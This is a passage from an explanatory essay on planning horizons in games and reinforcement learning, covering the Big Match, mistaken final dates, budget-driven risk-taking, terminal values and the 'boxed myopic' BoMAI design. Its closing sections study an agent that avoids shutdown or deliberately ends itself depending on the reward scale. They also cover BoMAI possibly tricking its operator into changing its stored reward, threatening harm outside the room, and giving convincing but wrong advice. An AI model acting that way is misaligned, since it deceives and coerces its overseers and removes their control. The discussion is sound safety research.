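Player 1 guesses 1 with probability 1/2 in the last round, 1/10 with nine rounds left and 1/100 with 99 left. In any given round, this probability goes to zero as the game gets longer, so in the limit player 1 never guesses 1. Player 2 can then write 1 every time, and player 1 gets nothing. As with the lazy immortal agent, every finite problem has a good solution, but the limit of these solutions is as bad as possible.

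Discounting leads to the same limit. With discount factor $\gamma$, the optimal probability of guessing 1 is $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ in every round, which is about 1% for $\gamma=0.99$ and goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The value is one half for every $\gamma$.

Every finite Markov decision process has a Blackwell-optimal stationary policy, but player 1 has no such strategy in the Big Match. If player 1 guesses 1 with the same positive probability in every round, player 2 can keep writing 0. Player 1 will eventually guess 1, which is wrong and irreversible, and get nothing from then on.

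Letting the probability depend on the date doesn't help. For any such rule, there is some round after which player 1 has almost no chance of guessing 1 for the first time. Player 2 can write 0 until that round and 1 afterwards. If player 1 guesses 1 early, the guess is wrong and the payoff is 0 forever. Otherwise, player 1 almost certainly keeps guessing 0 while player 2 writes 1. The long-run average is close to 0 in both cases.

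### One strategy for every long game

In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed that player 1 can get arbitrarily close to one half in the infinite Big Match by watching what player 2 has done. Player 1 picks a whole number $N$ and keeps a score $m$, which starts at $N$, goes up by 1 whenever player 2 writes 0 and goes down by 1 whenever player 2 writes 1. In each round, player 1 guesses 1 with probability

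$$\frac{1}{(m+1)^2}.$$

With $N=100$, the probability that player 1 makes the irreversible guess in the first round is about 1 in 10,000. If player 2 writes 0 every time, the score rises and this probability falls so fast that player 1 has only a 1 in 101 chance of ever making the guess. If player 1 never makes it, player 1 gets 1 unit in every round. If player 2 writes 1 every time, the score falls. By round 101 it reaches 0, and player 1 is certain to guess 1 if they haven't already. The guess is correct, so player 1 gets 1 unit in every later round.

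A cleverer opponent mixes 0s and 1s. To see what player 1 can still guarantee, give each score the worth

$$\phi(m)=\frac{m}{2(m+1)}.$$

Suppose the game reaches a score of $m$. If player 2 writes 0, player 1 either guesses 1 and gets nothing, or moves to a score of $m+1$. The expected worth is

$$\left(1-\frac1{(m+1)^2}\right)\phi(m+1)=\phi(m).$$

If player 2 writes 1, player 1 either guesses 1 and gets 1 unit forever, or moves to a score of $m-1$. The expected worth is again $\phi(m)$, so player 2 can't reduce it by any choice of numbers.

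If player 1 never makes the irreversible guess, the score never falls below zero, so player 2 has written at most $N$ more 1s than 0s. Player 1 has then been right in about half the rounds or more, which is at least as good as $\phi(m)$, since $\phi(m)$ is always below one half. Player 1 can therefore guarantee a long-run average of $\phi(N)=N/(2(N+1))$, about 0.495 for $N=100$.

The same calculation gives a guarantee for finite games. Over $n$ rounds, player 1's expected average is at least

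$$\frac{N}{2(N+1)}-\frac{N}{2n}.$$

With $N=100$, that is 0.490 for 10,000 rounds and 0.495 for a million. Player 1 doesn't need to know the length of the game, only that it is long. The loss compared with the value of one half is small, but Blackwell and Ferguson showed that no strategy for the infinite game avoids it entirely.

A game has a uniform value $v$ if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, player 1 has a single strategy that guarantees an average payoff of at least $v-\varepsilon$ in every sufficiently long game, and player 2 has a single strategy that holds player 1 to at most $v+\varepsilon$ in every such game. This is stronger than convergence of the finite-horizon values, because convergence allows a different strategy for each length.

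Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value. (A stochastic game is a Markov decision process in which several players observe the current state and choose actions at the same time.) In their construction, a player acts in each round as if discounting the future, but adjusts the discount factor to be more patient after doing well and less patient after doing badly. Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy has a similar effect in the Big Match, where more patience means a smaller chance of the irreversible guess.

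The proof builds on work by Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg, who showed in 1976 that the average value of a long finite game and the normalized value of a game with a discount factor close to 1 approach the same limit. Unlike the series for a single agent's stationary policy, the series for the value of a game can contain fractional powers of the interest rate. The value still changes slowly enough as $\gamma$ approaches 1 that a player can adjust the discount factor during the game without losing much.

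### When the values do not settle

Finite-horizon values may not converge outside finite games in which both players see the state. In 2013, Guillaume Vigeral constructed a zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and a continuous range of actions, in which the average value keeps oscillating as the number of rounds grows. In 2016, Bruno Ziliotto found an example with finitely many states, actions and signals, in which the players receive the same public signals but don't observe the state. It refuted Mertens's conjecture that the values converge in all finite games of this general type.

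The Big Match has a value of one half at every horizon, and the difficulty is finding one strategy that achieves nearly that much at all of them. In Vigeral's and Ziliotto's games, the value doesn't converge as the horizon grows, so a player can't replace a long horizon with an infinite one even to estimate the game's value.

*The turnpike theorems for Markov games* proves that in other zero-sum games that meet a condition on how the state can change, the average payoff converges and the optimal strategies for long horizons follow a turnpike pattern like the one for a single agent. A theorem of this kind needs some such condition because the optimal finite-horizon strategies in the Big Match converge to one that guarantees nothing.

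Finite horizons can also be a good approximation in games with very many players. In a mean-field game, the population is so large that one player has no noticeable effect on it, so each player responds only to how the population is distributed over the possible states. For such games with discounted costs, Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2025) prove in *Approximation of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria via Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria* that if equilibria for longer and longer horizons approach a limit, even along a subsequence, this limit is an equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game. If the players' costs and the changes of state also depend weakly enough on the population, the error shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows.

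These results are consistent with the prisoner's dilemma, where the finite-horizon equilibria also converge to an equilibrium of the infinite game. But the infinite prisoner's dilemma also has better equilibria, which depend on retaliation, and the finite-horizon equilibria don't converge to those. In a mean-field game, one player's deviation doesn't change the population, so the others have nothing to retaliate against. Aydın and colleagues also give conditions under which the infinite game has only one equilibrium for each starting distribution. Under those conditions, the finite-horizon equilibria converge to that equilibrium, and the infinite game has no better one.

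## When the assumed final date is wrong

A fixed lifetime has an obvious defence. Every real agent stops sooner or later, so a model with a last step seems to lose nothing. Hutter accepts the starting point and writes that a lifetime is in practice always finite, though large. But the defence needs four premises:

1. The agent stops.
2. Whoever sets the horizon knows when.
3. The agent's actions don't affect the date.
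4. Nothing after that date matters, either to the agent or to the people it acts for.

### Stopping at an unknown date

If an agent has a 5% chance of stopping after each step, it stops eventually with probability 1, but there is no date by which it is certain to have stopped.

We can still cut the model off at some late step. The chance that this agent is still running after 180 steps is about 1 in 10,000, so ignoring later steps has little effect. But the agent also has to weight each earlier step by the chance of reaching that step. If it assumes it will certainly reach step 180, it plans for nine times the 20 steps it can expect to run.

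In a discounted finite Markov decision process, a mistake about the final date does no harm while both the assumed and the true date are far enough away. In other problems, it can greatly reduce the agent's reward. The lazy agent, for example, can take $s^2$ days of holiday after $s$ days of work. If it assumes too late a date, planning for 10,100 days but stopping after 110, it works for the first 100 days and gets ten days of holiday instead of 100, a loss of 90%. If it assumes too early a date, planning for 110 days while someone keeps extending its life by another 110 until day 10,100, it gets 9,180 days of holiday instead of 10,000, a loss of about 8%.

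Assuming too early a final date can also be the worse mistake. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that can stay where it is for no reward, or jump. Jumping gives 1 unit and lands the agent in a trap where it loses 1 unit at every later step. With a lifetime of 100 steps, the best plan is to jump at step 100. If the run ends at step 99 instead, an agent following this plan misses 1 unit, but if the run continues until step 110, the agent ends up with −9.

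A simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for moving forward behaved similarly. When it was given the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and it would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

The best reply is that we only need to know how likely each final date is. Suppose the lazy agent will stop after either 110 or 10,100 days. It can work for ten days and then rest for 100. If it is still running on day 111, it can work for another 100 days and rest for the remaining 9,890. It then collects 100 units if it stops at the earlier date and 9,990 if it stops at the later one, so it loses at most ten units by not knowing the date.

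The agent can't easily learn these probabilities from its own experience, because it never observes its own end. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that it never stops or that it has a 5% chance of stopping after each step. If it is still running after 100 steps, it gives the second possibility a probability of only 0.6%. That inference is reasonable, because few agents with a 5% chance of stopping last 100 steps, but every one that does will wrongly conclude that it will almost certainly never stop.

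In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that as long as AIXI survives, the probability it assigns to dying on its actual path goes to zero, whatever the true probability is. It may still expect to die if it does something it hasn't tried.

### A date that depends on the agent

If people run a system for longer when it performs well, as Hutter expects, the agent has some control over the final date, which is a problem for the third premise as well as the second.

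Suppose the lazy agent's operator switches it off after five days in a row without reward. If the agent plans for a fixed 110 days, it starts with ten days of work and never reaches its first holiday. Hutter suggests giving later rewards less weight, so that the agent doesn't delay good results for a marginal gain. But with $\gamma=0.95$ the agent still starts with five days of work, so the operator switches it off before its first holiday. Its best policy is to work four days, rest 16 and repeat, which gives it a reward on 80% of days. It can find this policy only if its model of the environment includes the operator's rule.

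The standard reply to this objection is to model the end as part of the environment, and this works in general. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that may die acts exactly like one that may enter a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0. The agent can then plan as usual, without a last step.

However, treating death as a reward of 0 forever makes the zero point of the reward scale important. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids an action leading to certain death if rewards are never negative and it can still expect some reward. If all rewards are negative, the agent chooses that action, because 0 forever is the best available outcome. So once an agent can influence its own end, someone has to decide how good or bad ending is compared with continuing.

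### Risk and the horizon under a budget

Many agents stop when they run out of something, such as money, food or a customer's patience. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent with a budget $b$ that rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops. It can't lose more than it has, so with a budget of $b$ and an outcome worth $R$, it counts

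$$\tilde R=\max(-b,\,R).$$

The agent maximizes the expected sum of these capped rewards over at most $T$ rounds. Nobody has given it a taste for risk or safety, but the cap and the chance of stopping early both affect its choices:

- **With a large budget**, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. A budget that could cover the worst possible loss in every remaining round is always enough.
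- **With a small budget and few rounds left**, it tends to gamble, because it bears only part of a large loss.
- **With a small budget and many rounds left**, it tends to play safe, because going broke would cost it all the later rounds.

The paper's simplest example is a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays 1 unit. The gold coin pays 10 or costs 10 with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0. An agent that couldn't go broke would always choose silver.

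Now suppose the agent has a budget of 1. In a single round, silver gives it 1. With gold, it gains 10 half the time and loses 1 the other half, because it has only 1 to lose. Gold is therefore worth 4.5 on average.

With three rounds, we again work backward. If the agent flips gold and wins, it has 11 units and can expect to gain another 2.75 in the two remaining rounds. The expected gain from starting with gold is therefore $\tfrac12(10+2.75)-\tfrac12(1)=5.875$. If the agent starts with silver, it gains 1 unit, which brings it to 2, and can expect to gain another 4.5. That is a total expected gain of 5.5, which is less than 5.875, so the agent flips gold first.

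Always choosing silver for ten rounds earns 10. Flipping gold first gives the agent an even chance of losing the other nine rounds, so its expected value is only $\tfrac12(10+9)-\tfrac12(1)=9$.

| Rounds | Gold first | Silver first | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 1.00 | gold |
| 2 | 5.00 | 5.00 | either |
| 3 | 5.88 | 5.50 | gold |
| 5 | 6.72 | 6.63 | gold |
| 8 | 8.00 | 8.00 | either |
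| 9 | 8.50 | 9.00 | silver |
| 10 | 9.00 | 10.00 | silver |

In games of nine or more rounds, the agent starts with silver, but in some of them it still gambles later. With 12 rounds, it takes silver ten times, which brings its budget to 11, and then flips gold with two rounds left. If it loses, it still has 1 unit and flips gold again.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also estimate how much longer the horizon must be before a safer action replaces a risky one. An extra round is worth something only to an agent that survives to play it. Each extra round therefore helps the safer action more, roughly in proportion to $\beta$, the difference between the two actions' chances of surviving the next round. If $v$ is the value of the game at the short horizon, the number of extra rounds needed is approximately

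$$\Delta T\ \propto\ \frac{v}{\beta}.$$

In the coin game, $v$ is 4.5 for a single round and $\beta$ is one half. An extra round of silver is worth 1 unit, so with a constant of proportionality of 1, the estimate is nine extra rounds, while the true number is eight. In another example from the paper, an AI assistant has to keep a user satisfied enough to continue the conversation, and it stops giving the risky kind of answer at some $T$ between 100 and 200.

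The estimate is only a rule of thumb. It compares lower bounds on the two actions' values. It also treats the change as gradual, but in the coin game the agent is indifferent with two rounds and prefers gold again with three. The model also has a single resource and an agent that knows all the probabilities.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the coin game to several language models from 2024 and 2025. With three rounds and time to think, the three reasoning models chose gold, and with ten rounds they chose silver. Two models without reasoning chose silver in both games. The reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game when told to answer quickly. These results are weak evidence that the models understood the effect of the horizon. For ten rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated as if the agent had to pay its losses in full, and that assumption would have made silver the right choice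 for three rounds as well.

### When the principal cares about a longer period

The fourth premise, that nothing after the last step matters, is often false because the agent acts for someone else, whom economists call the principal. For example, a manager may leave before a bad investment fails, while the owners still bear the loss.

In the coin game, suppose the principal has to pay whatever the agent's budget doesn't cover. The agent's best plan for three rounds is worth 5.875 to the agent but only 0.25 to the principal. Three rounds of silver would be worth 3 to each.

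Punishing the bad outcome more severely doesn't help, because an agent with a budget of 1 loses 1 whether the penalty for the gold coin is 10 or 1,000. The principal can instead reward the safe outcome, but in a single round the reward for silver would have to exceed 4.5 for the agent to prefer it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the principal can always prevent an unwanted outcome in this way if some alternative action shares no possible outcomes with the action that leads to it. If every action could lead to the unwanted outcome, no choice of rewards can rule it out.

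The agent may also consider fewer rounds than the principal cares about, for instance because planning further ahead would take too much computing power. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, but the agent always plays as if the current round were the last. With a budget of 1, it flips gold. If it wins, it has 11 units, enough to make silver the better choice from then on. Even if the principal has no debts to pay, this way of playing is worth $\tfrac12(10+99)-\tfrac12(1)=54$, while 100 rounds of silver are worth 100.

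Extending the agent's horizon reduces this mismatch but doesn't make the agent bear the principal's debts, and the agent with 12 rounds still gambles near the end.

### Giving the last state a value

Instead of planning further ahead, the agent can count the state it leaves behind. It plans for $n$ steps and adds a terminal value $w(s)$ for the state $s$ it ends in:

$$r_1+\gamma r_2+\ldots+\gamma^{n-1}r_n+\gamma^{n}w(s).$$

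A fixed lifetime is the special case in which $w$ is 0 everywhere. If $w(s)$ is exactly what an optimal agent could still collect from $s$, planning one step ahead is enough to act optimally. In the take-or-invest example with $\gamma=0.9$, where state B is worth 20 and state A 18, an agent with this $w$ invests even at its last step.

Calculating the right terminal values requires solving the infinite problem, which the last step was meant to avoid. But rough values are often good enough. In this example, B is truly worth 2 units more than A, and the agent invests at its last step as long as $w$ makes the difference at least 1.12.

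More generally, suppose that $w$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. If the agent follows its plan for $n$ steps and acts optimally afterwards, it loses at most $2\gamma^n\varepsilon$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an error of 10 units, an agent that plans for 50 steps loses at most about 0.1. With a plan for one step, the loss could be 18, so terminal values must be much more accurate when the horizon is short.

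If the agent can stop early, the value of surviving rather than stopping matters as well as the differences between surviving states. In the coin game, suppose the agent gets a bonus $c$ for finishing with any money left. With a budget of 1 and one round to go, silver is worth $1+c$ and gold is worth $4.5+\tfrac12c$, so the agent chooses silver if $c$ is more than 7, the amount that seven further rounds of silver would pay.

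A terminal value also assumes that someone will be there after the final date to benefit from it. Suppose the terminal value gives the lazy agent one unit for every day of holiday it has earned but not taken. The agent then works all 110 days of its life, because doing so earns it 12,100 days of holiday. If it really does stop after 110 days, all of that holiday goes unused.

An agent can also learn terminal values from experience. Researchers in reinforcement learning often stop a simulation after a fixed number of steps and restart it somewhere else, so that the agent sees a variety of situations. Pardo and colleagues argue that many programs then wrongly treat the time limit as a real ending, after which there is no more reward. Their remedy is to use the agent's own estimate of what the last state is worth:

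$$v(s)=\mathbb E\left[r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\ldots+\gamma^{T-t-1}r_T+\gamma^{T-t}v(S_T)\right].$$

Here $s$ is the state at step $t$, $S_T$ is the state at the time limit, and $r_{t+1}$ is the reward for the action at step $t$. The method isn't circular, because a state that comes last in one run can come early in another, where the agent sees what follows.

They illustrate the difference with a small grid in which one corner gives a reward of 50, another gives 20, and each move subtracts 1. Every run lasts at most three steps. If the limit is real and the agent knows how much time is left, it should go to the nearest rewarded corner it can reach in time and otherwise stay put. If the limit exists only for training, the agent should head for the corner with the larger reward, and it learned to do so with the corrected estimates. An agent that treated the limit as real but couldn't see the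 remaining time learned neither policy and always headed for the nearest rewarded corner, even when it couldn't get there in time.

With the same correction, the simulated one-legged robot trained in runs of only 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps. In 2022, the maintainers of Gym, the software library that supplied many of these tasks, replaced its single end-of-run signal with separate signals for real endings and time limits.

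Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on reliable estimates. If every run starts in the same place and stops after 200 steps, the agent may never see states that take longer to reach. They recommend varying the starting state, which is possible in a simulation but often not for an agent that runs only once.

### A short horizon on purpose

A short horizon can also be a safety measure. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) worry that a very capable agent would try to gain power over people so that it could give itself the highest possible reward for the rest of its life. They designed an agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), that has no use for such power.

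BoMAI works in episodes of $m$ steps and tries to maximize only the reward from the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all its remaining rewards are 0. BoMAI can affect the outside world only after the door has opened, and by then it can't gain any more reward for that episode.

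The reward scale matters here too. BoMAI's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it never gains by making the operator leave early. If they lay between −1 and 0, it would have a reason to do so.

BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when BoMAI expects to learn enough from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and that the chance of the mentor taking over goes to zero. A follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), stresses that these results depend on exploring to gain information, because random exploration fails in general environments.

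The short horizon protects people only if BoMAI believes that its reward is final when the door opens. It might instead suspect that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that somebody could change this number after the episode. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into getting the number changed. Both beliefs fit everything BoMAI has seen, as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

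Cohen and colleagues favour the harmless belief by giving a model of the world less weight the more memory it needs to predict what happens during an episode. A model that uses $\ell$ units of memory gets a weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is below 1 (and unrelated to the survival difference above). They argue that a model that also tracks how BoMAI's actions change the outside world during the episode needs more memory than one that tracks only the room.

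Their safety theorem says that as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. It relies on several assumptions:

- The true environment is among the models BoMAI considers.
- Every sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the truth does.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

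Little evidence supports the memory assumption. Cohen and colleagues looked at successful programs on a public leaderboard and found that those for larger environments used more memory. They present this only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption.

A more serious objection is that the guarantee holds only in the limit. It gives no number of episodes after which BoMAI is safe, and one bad episode before then might cause a disaster. Making $\beta$ smaller favours harmless models but lowers the weight of accurate models that need a lot of memory, so it may slow learning. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI should learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They concede that this argument is informal.

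BoMAI might also threaten the operator with harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Since it doesn't care what happens outside, it would have no reason to call off the harm afterwards. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing.

Even if BoMAI has no goals outside the room, its operator cares about what happens there. The operator gives the reward before anyone can test BoMAI's advice, so BoMAI has a reason to be convincing but no separate reason to be right. Cohen and colleagues consider this a nuisance rather than a danger, because people can discover a bad answer and try again. In the next episode, for example, the operator can ask BoMAI for the best argument against its earlier proposal. This works well for mistakes that people notice quickly, but it is much less reassuring for a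 proposal whose faults take years to appear, because people may have acted on it many times by then.
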